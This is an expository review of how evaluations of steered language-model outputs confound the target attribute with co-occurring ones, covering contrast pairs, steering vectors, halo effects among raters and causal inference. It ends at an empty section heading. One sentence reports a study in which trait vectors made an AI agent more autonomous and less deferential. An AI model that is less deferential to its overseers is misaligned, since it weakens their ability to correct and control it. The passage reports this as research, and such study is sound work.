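# Confounded attributes in human evaluation of steered model behavior

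## What is steering, and how do people judge whether it worked?

Steering means changing a language model's output toward a chosen attribute, such as an emotion, tone of voice, personality trait, moral value or subject, without retraining the model. Researchers do this by changing either the instructions the model receives or the numbers it computes while it writes. Someone then has to read the output and decide whether it has the attribute.

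Suppose a researcher steers a model toward stories with kind characters. Raters who do not know which stories came from the steered model give those stories higher kindness scores than ordinary ones. But most of the steered stories are now also about families. The higher scores could mean that the characters became kinder, or that their kindness hardly changed and raters find family stories warmer whatever the characters do.

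Kindness is the target attribute here, which the researcher set out to change. The family theme is a co-occurring attribute, which tends to appear with the target. The two appear together partly because of how researchers build the steering tool.

### How activation steering works

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a list of numbers, typically several thousand, that holds what the model has computed about it so far. These numbers, called activations, define a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Some directions in that space correspond roughly to things a person can name, such as joy or formality. Activation steering pushes the activations along one of these directions while the model generates text.

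To find the direction, researchers usually collect contrast pairs, which are matched texts with and without the attribute. For kindness, a pair might be two stories with the same opening, one with a kind hero and one with an indifferent hero. The researchers run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, subtract, and average over all the pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

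Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the text with the attribute in pair $i$, $h_i^{-}$ is the activation for its partner, and $v$ is the steering vector. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the method goes by the name "difference of means". While the model writes, the researchers add the vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

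$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. At zero the model writes as usual, and a negative value steers it away from the attribute. Implementations vary. For example, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale the vector to length one and then set the strength in proportion to the size of each token's activations.

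Steering a model too strongly makes its text much less fluent. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama model toward emotions by adding vectors at every layer. With one set of vectors, a strength of 0.55 produced the intended emotion in 72.7% of open-ended texts, with fluency at 4.5 out of 5. Raising the strength to 0.80 increased the share to 92.4% but lowered fluency to 2.4.

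The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common and keeps whatever differs between them on average, including differences nobody intended or noticed. If the kind stories in the pairs are more often about families than the unkind ones, the vector partly represents family as well as kindness. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, takes its texts with the concept from GPT-4o-mini and its texts without it from the model being steered. The difference of means can therefore also pick up differences between the two models' prose.

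To measure how severe this can be, Xenos and colleagues built training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. They computed vectors by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for the target concept. The resulting vectors pointed largely toward the topic, and their cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The benchmark score fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306. The stray topic damaged the output enough to show up in an ordinary evaluation, but a family theme in a story may not damage the output at all.

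### Steering by prompt

The simpler way to steer a model is to put an instruction such as "write kind characters" before the user's request, perhaps with a few examples, and leave the activations unchanged. There is no $\alpha$ to set the strength, so the researcher has to adjust it through wording. Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied the intensity words in their prompts, but when the prompts included examples, the share of texts showing the target emotion moved only from 84.6% to 87.3%. Fluency stayed above 4.5. Compared with prompts, vectors gave them finer control over intensity but somewhat worse text.

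Whether prompting or a steering vector has the stronger effect depends on the attribute. Prompting beat every other method that Wu and colleagues tested. A newer kind of vector, tested by Xenos and colleagues, did worse than prompting on the concepts in the same benchmark but better on emotion, personality and truthfulness in all three of their models. Vectors can also have severe side effects. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 under activation steering and about 88 under prompting, and the responses of the steered models were often completely off the user's topic.

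Prompting may not avoid the family problem, since a model asked to invent kind characters will probably draw on the same associations. But the researcher can at least add "and no families" to the prompt. With a vector, the researcher has to build that exclusion into the contrast pairs or the vector arithmetic.

### How people and programs score the result

The simplest format is a rating scale. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), a study of steering for empathy and negotiation, people rated replies from 1 to 5 on content quality, contextual fit, emotional quality and naturalness. Steered replies scored 0.81 to 1.12 points higher than unsteered ones on all four scales. Because the scores rose together, they are hard to interpret. The replies may have improved in all four respects, or a good impression on one scale may have raised the other scores, which psychologists call a halo effect.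 Other studies use rating scales to measure how the effect changes with steering strength. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), for example, draws on more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people.

In a blind comparison, raters see steered and unsteered text, or text from rival methods, without knowing which is which. They may score each text separately or choose between two. Xenos and colleagues used separate scores: 23 people rated 296 responses from four steering methods and the unsteered model. Blinding keeps raters from looking for joy in a text because they know it is supposed to be joyful. But if steering toward joy also produces more stories about families, blind raters still read those stories, and the family content can still affect their scores.

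Human raters are slow and expensive, so programs do most of the scoring. One kind is a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate whether an attribute is present. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that uses the activations in the steered model's last layer instead of the finished text. They checked it against an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. They took the combinations of attributes on which the classifier showed the largest gap between two steering methods and tested whether the judge's scores favoured the same method. The scores did so in 10 of 15 cases, where chance would give seven or eight.

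The judge in *AxBench* gives each response a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, and a response with 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. The formula usefully penalizes a method that forces the concept in while neglecting everything else. It also penalizes unwanted content, through $i$, but only where the instruction fixes what the response should contain. One of the prompts that Xenos and colleagues used for emotions asks for a short story about someone going grocery shopping. If the same prompt were used for kindness, a story in which a father takes his two daughters to the shop and pays for a stranger's bread could get full marks on all three scales, even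 though neither the prompt nor the concept calls for a father or daughters.

Some evaluations go further and combine all the attributes into a single score. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instructs its judge to give a response a 1 if it contains the concept and is also coherent and relevant, and a 0 if the concept is missing.

### The questions evaluators answer

In a target-only rating, raters score the target attribute and no other content attribute, though they usually score general quality as well. *UniSteer* (2026) is typical, with one score for the target trait and one for coherence. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) uses this format to evaluate a method that steers several attributes at once by rotating the activations. *C3TG* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) uses it with human experts, who rate stories controlled by mixing the word probabilities of several models and then rewriting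 the draft.

| Work | Who scores | Target | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | five experts | relevance to the requested attributes, 1–5 | fluency and diversity, 1–5 |
| Oozeer and colleagues | LLM judge | presence of the target attributes, 0–10 | coherence, 0–100, in a separate step |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | LLM judge | each target attribute, 0–10 | coherence, 0–100 |
| Xenos and colleagues | 23 people, and an LLM judge | concept, 0–2 | fluency and relevance to the instruction, 0–2 |

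Oozeer and colleagues explicitly tell the judge to rate each text "focusing only on the presence of the target attributes". They also choose the steering strength to make the target as visible as possible, using a 12-step search for the largest strength at which the text still counts as coherent. The search allows the content to drift as long as the text makes sense. They confirmed that their method left the models' accuracy on exam-style questions intact, but exam answers cannot show whether replies steered toward empathy also became more casual.

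That worry has some basis. In one small Llama model, Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone. If both vectors have length one, moving one unit along the empathetic direction also means moving 0.46 units along the casual one. The judge scores both tones when both are targets, but the form doesn't include casualness when empathy is the only target.

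One of their published examples shows a clear shift in content. Asked about the best practices for sustainable living, the unsteered model lists ten, including saving energy, shorter showers, public transport and solar panels. After steering toward a casual and empathetic tone, the answer keeps recycling, planting trees and getting involved in the community, drops the advice on energy, showers and transport, and adds "Choose Kindness", celebrating one's wins and self-care. The judge's score rises from 5 to 9 for empathy and from 3 to 8 for casualness, while coherence is 90 both before and after. Self-care can fairly be counted as part of empathy, since the definition given to the judge includes concern for the reader's wellbeing, and where a target ends depends on how the researcher defines it. But no definition of empathy explains the loss of the transport advice.

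These papers mostly aim to compare steering methods. A target score and a quality check are enough for that only if the methods introduce similar amounts of other content along with the target attribute. Otherwise, a method can score higher on the target because it introduces more of that other content.

### Two questions inside one score

The kindness score in the opening example merges two questions. Did the target change? And did only the target change?

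An off-target effect is a change that steering causes in an attribute other than the target, and specificity is the degree to which steering changes only the target. If steering brought the families into the stories, they are an off-target effect, and the vector has low specificity for kindness even if the characters are very kind. Two attributes are confounded when they change together in a study, so researchers cannot tell which one caused an effect. Confounding is a property of the study, so a better study could avoid it even if the vector still produced the same family stories. If the study also included kind stories without families and family stories without kindness, the researcher could work out which attribute the raters were responding to.

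Someone who wants pleasant bedtime stories may care only about the first question. A researcher who wants to claim that the vector controls kindness needs to answer the second. So does a company that plans to use the vector in a customer-service assistant, where mentions of grandmothers would be irrelevant. Even the answer to the first question can be wrong, because raters who respond to the family theme may give higher kindness scores when kindness has not changed.

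Li and colleagues used classifiers to measure changes in the attributes that were not targets. Their measure, Drift, is the average absolute change in the scores of all those attributes. In one test they tried to increase romance and love, which tend to rise together, while holding the other attributes constant. On classifier scores that run from 0 to 1, Drift was 0.31 for a rival method, 0.29 for a plain prompt and 0.18 for their own system. Because Drift is an average, 0.18 could mean that many attributes changed a little or that one changed a lot. The five experts who rated the system's stories had no scale for recording either kind of change.

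## How can a rating credit steering with the wrong attribute?

When family stories raise a kindness score, the cause may be the steering vector, the model, the rater, the test prompts, or several of these at once. The causes cannot be identified from the score alone, and they need different fixes. For example, better contrast pairs will not correct a rater's assumption that every grandmother is kind.

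### The contrast pairs mix the attributes

Suppose that a story's activation depends on only two things, whether the characters are kind and whether the story has a family theme:

$$h = K u_k + F u_f + \text{noise}$$

$K$ is 1 if the characters are kind and 0 if not, and $F$ does the same for the family theme. The directions $u_k$ and $u_f$ stand for kindness and family. Now suppose that 80% of the kind stories and 30% of the others have a family theme. (These numbers are invented, like all those in the kindness examples below.) The average activation is $u_k + 0.8u_f$ for the kind stories and $0.3u_f$ for the others, so the difference of means is

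$$v = u_k + 0.5\,u_f$$

Adding this vector pushes the model toward kindness and half as hard toward families. The second term would vanish if the family theme were equally common in both sets, which is why researchers balance their contrast pairs. Image editing has the same problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction that also encodes gender because most of the old people in the data are men.

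The same stories would also give a family vector with kindness in it. If half the stories have kind characters, then 73% of the family stories and 22% of the rest do, and the family vector is $u_f + 0.51u_k$. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.80 even if $u_k$ and $u_f$ are equally long and at right angles.

In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) measured how much of this overlap between directions comes from the data. They worked with a model that represents images and captions, and labelled every image for all 256 concepts in their list. They then estimated all the directions in one regression, so each direction reflected the difference its concept makes when the other 255 stay fixed. The typical overlap was 0.111, compared with 0.171 when they used simple differences of means, so roughly a third of the overlap came from concepts occurring together in the data. The rest may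 come from the model's own representations, or from concepts missing from the list, which the regression cannot adjust for.

A mixed vector is easy to miss because it often does well when tested on detecting its concept. In the same study, the simple difference-of-means directions detected their concepts in new images better than the directions from the full method, which also trained the representations to keep concepts apart. They scored 0.907 against 0.868, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A co-occurring concept is a useful clue to the target concept, as a family theme is to kindness.

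Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found an extreme case in a reasoning task. A small Llama model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and it never recognised a contradiction. Success on those items meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment", so a vector computed from successes minus failures mostly pushed the model toward answering "contradiction". The vector raised accuracy from zero to 100% when applied only to the contradictions, which would have looked like a perfect repair if nothing else had been tested. But it cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on rules the model had already mastered, where the second sentence always followed from the first.

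In many contrasts, the two sets of texts differ in more than two ways. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took the texts with the attribute from a set of biomedical research questions and the texts without it from general instructions. They then split the differences between the two sets into components. In one Qwen model, these included cell-signalling vocabulary, treatment jargon, talk of diseases and a tendency to frame any topic as a research finding. A rater asked only whether the steered answers had become more medical could say yes because of any of these. Balancing would help only with differences the researcher has thought of, and Xenos and colleagues warn that hidden imbalances can remain even in balanced data.

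Balancing also requires examples of every combination, and some are hard to find. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, wanted a model that could be warm toward a therapy patient without being sycophantic, or agreeing to whatever the patient wants. Steering a Llama model away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. The data contained almost no examples that were warm but not sycophantic, and the researchers suspect that some texts written to show one trait showed both. They then transformed the activations to put the two traits' vectors at right angles, and steered sycophancy down and warmth up together. Warmth reached 42, compared with 30 for the untransformed vectors, but this was still far below the original 61.5, so the method had not fully separated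 the two traits.

### The model writes the attributes together

Even a vector that contained only $u_k$ could put families in many of the stories. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects those that follow. Steering toward kindness makes a tender opening more likely, and tender openings may often lead to grandmothers in the model's training texts. In that case, the families come from the model's learned associations, not from the vector.

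According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), two features can change independently only if their directions are at right angles. Right angles may be necessary, but they don't guarantee independence, because later layers transform the activation after the vector is added. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how well the similarity between vectors predicts side effects among 67 behaviors. It explained at most 23% of the variation in any of their three models. Some pairs of behaviors affected each other in opposite directions. Steering one Gemma model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is a single number, so it cannot predict both results.

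These effects vary greatly in size. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, but the change in carelessness was 18% as large as the change in nervousness. By contrast, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including the one for deference, all mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential. Neither result shows whether the second attribute was already in the vector or entered as the model wrote, but the distinction makes no difference to a rater who scores only the target.

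### Raters infer the target from the other attribute

Whatever brings the families into the stories, they distort a kindness rating only if raters respond to them. Suppose that the average rating of a story is

$$R = 2 + 2K + F$$

Raters were asked only about kindness, but a kind character adds two points to a story's base rating of 2, and a family theme adds one. Steering raises the share of kind stories from 40% to 50% and the share of family stories from 30% to 80%. The mean rating rises from $2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 3.1$ to $2 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 3.8$.

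Of the 0.7-point rise, 0.2 comes from kindness and 0.5 from families. A reader who thinks that the ratings track kindness alone divides 0.7 by two and concludes that the share of kind stories rose by 35 percentage points. It rose by 10. In general, the reader's estimate is

$$\Delta K + \frac{b_F}{b_K}\,\Delta F$$

where $\Delta K$ and $\Delta F$ are the true changes in the two shares and $b_K$ and $b_F$ are the points that each attribute adds to the rating. If kindness had not changed at all, the mean would still have risen by 0.5 and the reader would have inferred a rise of 25 points.

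A family theme could add a point in two ways. The rater may correctly see that nobody in the story does anything kind, but score it generously because they enjoyed it, which would be a halo effect. Or the rater may see kindness that is not there, because a grandmother at a kitchen table suggests it. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) separates the property a writer puts into a text from the property a reader perceives there. The two properties have the same effect only if readers perceive the writer's intent correctly. A rater who sees kindness in every grandmother does not meet that condition, even though the guess is often right for ordinary stories, where grandmothers and kindness do go together.

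Collecting more ratings does not help, because it only measures the 0.7 more precisely. Randomly assigning stories to raters does not help either, because it makes the two groups of raters similar but the stories still differ in two ways. Researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out, but their question is about one attribute inside the text.

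Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about steering in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They steer models to write texts for experiments on readers, such as one on what makes a comment at a council meeting seem civil. They write that steering is rarely "surgical", so the steered texts are not true counterfactuals, which would differ from the originals only in the target. They prove that the difference in mean ratings equals the effect of the target if everything else that matters to readers is distributed the same way in both groups of texts. That condition fails when family themes appear in 30% of one group and 80% of the other.

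### The test prompts invite both attributes

If a test prompt asks for a bedtime story about a grandmother's birthday, most of the stories will have a family theme and kind characters even without steering. An evaluator who looks only at the steered stories would credit the vector with what the prompt produced. Unsteered stories from the same prompt provide a baseline, but two problems remain. Stories that already score near the top of the kindness scale have little room to rise, and steering may work only on prompts that already favor the target attribute.

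Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, measured that second effect in a system that writes headlines for news articles. The system is trained on articles prefixed with the word "long" or "short", called a control code, so it does not use steering in the strict sense. From an article's text alone, a classifier could tell whether the original headline was long or short in 73% of cases, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common class. Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and some words were strong clues, such as "Saildrone" for a short headline and "usa today" for a long one.

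The new headlines had the requested length 89.6% of the time when the code matched the length of the article's original headline, and 64.1% of the time when it did not. An evaluation that used only matching codes would have shown almost 90% control, while one that requested both lengths for every article would have shown 77%. Similarly, prompts about grandmothers already favor kind characters, so a high kindness score on them is weak evidence that the vector could produce a kind character in a story about a tax audit.

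Such prompts also yield few stories that have one attribute without the other. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) lists conditions, set out by the political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer, for crediting an effect to an attribute of a text. One is that the attributes must not always occur together, because then no one could tell which of them affected the rating. Another is that any unmeasured feature that influences the rating must be independent of the measured ones. A target-only rating of family stories probably violates this second condition, because it leaves the family theme unmeasured.

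### Causal accounts of controlled text

Chai and colleagues took their explanation from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations. Hu and Li (2021), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, had already applied it to models trained to write text with a given attribute. Their starting point is that such a model learns what text with the attribute usually looks like, including everything that usually comes with it. If $x$ is the text, $a$ the requested attribute and $z$ the other factors, the model learns

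$$p(x \mid a) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\,p(z \mid a)$$

The last term brings in the other factors as often as they occur alongside the attribute. Hu and Li wanted the distribution that results from setting the attribute independently of everything else, which they write with a "do":

$$p(x \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\,p(z)$$

A model of the second type keeps the other factors at their overall frequency. In the kindness example, 80% of the kind stories and 30% of the others have a family theme. A model of the first type would put families in 80% of its kind stories. If half of all the stories are kind, a model of the second type would put them in 55% of its kind stories.

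Hu and Li built a collection of Yelp reviews in which 90% of the restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of the other reviews were negative. They trained a conventional model and a causal model to write positive or negative reviews, then asked people to label the sentiment and subject of each result. With the conventional model, 80% of the reviews had the requested sentiment, and 73% had the subject that goes with that sentiment in the training data, where 50% would mean no connection. With the causal model, the figures were 97% and 56%.

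Their experiments also show what raters would have missed by labelling only the target. In online biographies, where gender was the target and occupation the other factor, the conventional model already produced the requested gender 96% of the time. Raters labelling only gender would have found almost nothing to improve, yet 82% of the biographies had the stereotyped type of occupation. On the Yelp reviews, a simplified version of the causal model raised the share with the requested sentiment from 80.3% to 91.1%, according to a classifier. It also strengthened the connection between sentiment and subject, from 78.9% to 89.2%, so raters judging only sentiment would have seen an improvement and missed the stronger connection.

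Hu and Li were concerned with what else ends up in the text. Chai and colleagues added that the correlations can also weaken control of the target, because the model partly follows the article when it should follow the code. Their main remedy was to have a first model write a new headline for every article, long if the original was short and short if it was long. They discarded the headlines that missed the intended length, added the rest to the original training data and retrained. On a test with equal numbers of long and short headlines, this raised control from 78.0% to 82.5%.

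They used the same remedy for search advertisements. Five professional judges sorted each ad into one of nine categories instead of rating the requested category directly. By that measure, control rose from 52.1% to 58.4%. Measured by a classifier, it rose from 68.1% to 80.5%, but the classifier had also been used in selecting the training examples, so the human figures are probably the better guide.

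### Common cause or chain

Steering can add families to the stories in two ways. If the vector contains $u_f$, steering is a common cause of kindness and families, and each affects the rating separately. This is confounding in the strict sense. Alternatively, steering makes the characters kinder, kind characters bring families into the plot, and the families raise the rating. In this causal chain, families are one of the means by which kindness affects the rating.

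| Claim based on the ratings | Common cause | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Steering raised the mean rating by the observed amount | correct | correct |
| Making characters kinder raised it by that amount | wrong | correct |
| The observed amount measures how much kinder the characters became | wrong | wrong |

The arrangement matters in the middle row. If kindness brings in the families, their contribution to the rating is part of the total effect of kindness. Similarly, doctors who study how exercise affects blood pressure do not subtract the part that comes from weight loss, because the exercise caused the weight loss. Counting the families' contribution would be an error only in a claim about kindness with the family content held fixed. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) similarly distinguishes the effect of changing one attribute while the others stay fixed from the effect of assigning a label,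 which may change other attributes too. An experiment that compares steered with unsteered stories measures the second type of effect.

In the rating example, however, a chain can explain at most 10 points of the 50-point rise in the share of family stories. The share of kind stories rose by only 10 points. If families enter stories only through kindness, and a story is either kind or not, the share of family stories can't rise by more than that. At least 40 points must have come from somewhere else, most likely from the vector.

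The reader would also have been misled much less if steering had added families only by making characters kinder. If half of the newly kind stories had gained a family, the share of family stories would have risen by 5 points and the mean rating by 0.25, and the reader would have inferred a 12.5-point increase in kindness when the actual increase was 10. The error could be larger in practice because kindness comes in degrees, so stories that were already kind could become kinder and gain families too. But if families also become more common in the steered stories whose characters stayed unkind, kindness is unlikely to be the cause.

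### When the overlap belongs to the concept

Sometimes the second attribute is part of what the target means. Generosity is part of kindness, so raters who give generous characters higher kindness scores are rating correctly. A family theme is different, because a character with no relatives can be kind to strangers. To distinguish these cases, evaluators can ask whether a text could clearly have the target without the other attribute.

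Two attributes can often occur together without one being part of what the other means. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found that steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits depend substantially on one another. These traits are also linked in humans. *ActTraitBench* (2026), which infers personality traits from decisions, found that some decisions meant to reveal one trait also correlated with questionnaire scores for another. But the traits were already correlated in people's questionnaire answers, at −0.44 for extraversion and neuroticism and 0.39 for extraversion and conscientiousness. The paper concludes that at least part of the overlap in its test reflects how the traits naturally occur together rather than a flaw in the test. The same may be true of some of the overlap between steering vectors. But many extraverts are neurotic, so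 calmness is not part of what extraversion means, and a rater who scores a character as more extraverted because it is calm is still making a mistake, though an understandable one.

Removing all overlap between steering vectors can weaken the intended effect. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the vectors for agreeableness and openness shared a component, and forcing all the trait vectors to right angles with one another made steering much weaker. The paper attributes this to the altered vectors pushing the model away from its natural range of activations. Another possibility is that the shared component was part of what made the text agreeable.

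Warmth and sycophancy are easier to judge. In one example from Ogasawara and colleagues, a patient feels low and wants to eat ice cream. The reply is understanding but also mentions the drawbacks and suggests something healthier. It is plainly warm and not sycophantic, even if such replies were rare in the data used to derive the vectors.

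## Do raters and automatic judges keep attributes apart?

A reply can be warm without being sycophantic, but a rater who likes a reply for its warmth may mistake flattery in it for kindness, or not notice the flattery at all. Psychologists have studied this kind of error for about a century, mostly in ratings of people, and have found it as hard to prove as evaluators of steered text have.

### One instructor, two impressions

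Nisbett and Wilson (1977) produced the error deliberately in *The Halo Effect*. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half the students saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed class discussion, and the other half saw him play a cold one who set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students then said how much they would like him as a teacher, and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

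The students liked the warm version much more, rating it 5.48 on an eight-point scale against 3.18 for the cold version. The two groups also disagreed about things that should have been the same in both videos. Most students in the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most in the cold group found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, which the cold group overwhelmingly found irritating.

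Perhaps he smiled more when playing the warm teacher. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. A group that small could have missed a modest difference, and without sound they could not tell whether he softened his accent for the warm role. The result for appearance is therefore stronger than the result for the accent.

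A general impression can also affect a rating in a weaker way. A rater who knows nothing about a man's honesty may assume he is honest because he is likable. These students did not have to guess, because they could see the man's face. The experiment suggests that raters who read a whole story, and see everything its characters do, can still let a general impression affect how they rate the characters' kindness.

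Asking the raters doesn't help much either. When the experimenters asked some of the students whether their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. They asked other students whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold teacher said all three had made them like him less. Few students recognised that the teacher's warm or cold act had changed their ratings, though those who saw the cold teacher could be partly right if all three traits really were unattractive.

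### True and illusory halo

Ratings of two attributes can also correlate because the attributes themselves are correlated. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, call a real correlation between attributes "true halo" and the influence of a general impression on specific ratings "halo rater error", also known as illusory halo.

A small model shows why the two are hard to separate. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the true levels of two attributes in a text, each with variance 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The rater's general impression $G$ also has variance 1 and, to keep things simple, is unrelated to both attributes. It might reflect how much the rater enjoyed the setting. The impression enters both ratings with weight $g$:

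$$R_X = X + gG, \qquad R_Y = Y + gG$$

The correlation between the two ratings is then

$$r = \frac{\rho + g^2}{1 + g^2}$$

An $r$ of 0.7 can arise when the attributes correlate at 0.7 and the rater has no halo, when they correlate at 0.4 and $g$ is 1, or when they are uncorrelated and $g$ is about 1.5. Someone who sees only the ratings cannot tell these cases apart.

Nisbett and Wilson describe another way two ratings can correlate, even when neither judgment influences the other. Suppose a football player likes hearty men and finds brawny men good-looking, while a drama student likes witty men and finds lean men good-looking. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, although the two students admire different people. Raters of steered stories may likewise have their own ideas of kindness, each of which tends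 to occur with something else the rater enjoys.

The correlation between ratings may not follow the true correlation closely. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlation between attributes varied widely. The correlations in their ratings changed only a little, and only extreme differences between the tapes changed them reliably. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) reviewed the research and recommended that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures, partly because nobody had resolved the confusion between true and illusory halo.

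*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of interview scores, notes that a general impression can make specific ratings more accurate when the impression is accurate, so removing it may do more harm than good. But impressions can also mislead. In one experiment the study describes, people expected students with attractive faces to do better academically, but attractiveness did not predict the students' performance.

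An association that helps raters judge ordinary text can mislead them on steered text. If a steering vector increases mentions of family more than it increases kindness, a rater who assumes that grandmothers are kind will be wrong more often about steered stories than about unsteered ones. A rater who did well on ordinary text in a pilot test could therefore do badly when comparing steered and unsteered stories, which is the comparison the researcher cares about.

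### Criteria that move together in generated text

Researchers have long known that ratings of generated text on different criteria correlate. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys about twenty years of criticism of such evaluations and lists "the correlation between dimensions that should not be correlated" among the confounders. Vague questions probably contribute, since a rater who has to guess what "fluency" covers can easily let other qualities affect the score. The paper cites a review by Howcroft and colleagues in which 279 of 478 questions about text quality did not define the criterion.

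The survey suggests collecting each criterion in a separate task, which costs more. The evidence comes from *RankME* (2018), which tested three systems that turned a structured list of facts into sentences. For each of 300 outputs, crowdworkers judged informativeness (whether the text included all the useful facts), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written it) and overall quality. In one version, they saw the facts and scored all three criteria together. In the other, each criterion had its own task, and people judging naturalness did not see the facts.

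The researchers repeated both versions with three scoring methods. The first was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a rater who thinks a text is twice as good as a reference text gives it twice the reference's score. The third, which gave the paper its name, combined magnitude estimation with a ranking of all the systems' outputs.

| Correlation between | Scoring method | All criteria together | Separate tasks |
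|---|---|---|---|
| naturalness and quality | six-point scale | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| naturalness and quality | magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| naturalness and quality | with ranking | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| informativeness and quality | six-point scale | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| informativeness and quality | magnitude estimation | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| informativeness and quality | with ranking | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The correlation between naturalness and quality disappeared, but the one between informativeness and quality rose. The researchers suspect that informativeness and quality stayed linked because raters saw the facts in both tasks. If so, hiding the facts may explain much of the drop in the correlation between naturalness and quality, and separating the tasks may explain less of it than the survey implies. The experiment made both changes at once, so it cannot separate their effects. *Evaluating the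 State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a larger comparison of 21 systems, has the same limitation because it also adopted both changes together.

A correlation of zero is also a little suspicious, because raters were explicitly told to consider fluency when judging quality, so naturalness and quality ought to correlate somewhat. On the six-point scale, raters in the separate task hardly agreed with one another about naturalness (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement), and scores that noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. With ranking, agreement rose to 0.42, but the correlation stayed near zero. Perhaps the three systems' sentences differed too little in naturalness, since no scoring method gave a clear ranking of the systems on it. In any case, the separate tasks may have removed some true halo along with the illusory kind.

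Scores for steered text are correlated in the same way. In *PILOT*, Cisar, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) used prompts to steer three models to write as particular personas, such as an academic researcher. Some prompts described the persona in words, some gave a profile with scores from 0 to 100 for features such as emotional tone and pronoun use, and some did both. Trained linguists, who did not know which prompt had produced each text, rated the texts from 1 to 3 on quality, helpfulness, human-likeness and adherence to the requested content.

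Across 567 responses, human-likeness correlated with quality at 0.68 and with helpfulness at 0.70, and quality correlated with helpfulness at 0.71. The small model produced these same figures in three different ways. Natural phrasing and concrete detail may make a text both more human-like and more helpful, or a linguist who enjoyed the text may have raised every score. Cisar and colleagues could have helped separate these explanations by measuring helpfulness without relying on the linguists' opinion, or by changing one attribute while holding the others fixed, but they did neither.

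Content adherence correlated with the other three criteria at only 0.25 to 0.38, but its mean score was 2.90 out of 3. Nearly every text got the top mark, so the scores varied too little for the low correlations to show that the linguists judged content adherence independently.

The ratings also did not reflect differences that the same linguists described in their comments. None of the four average scores differed significantly between the types of prompt. Yet with worded descriptions, more than 43% of the responses from two of the models stated the persona explicitly, with phrases like "As a researcher". With profiles alone, the linguists called 31% of the texts too impersonal. The profiles had separate entries for prosocial language and for references to family, but the linguists had no scale for either, so the scores could not have shown whether a prompt that changed one also changed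 the other.

### Changing the label and keeping the text

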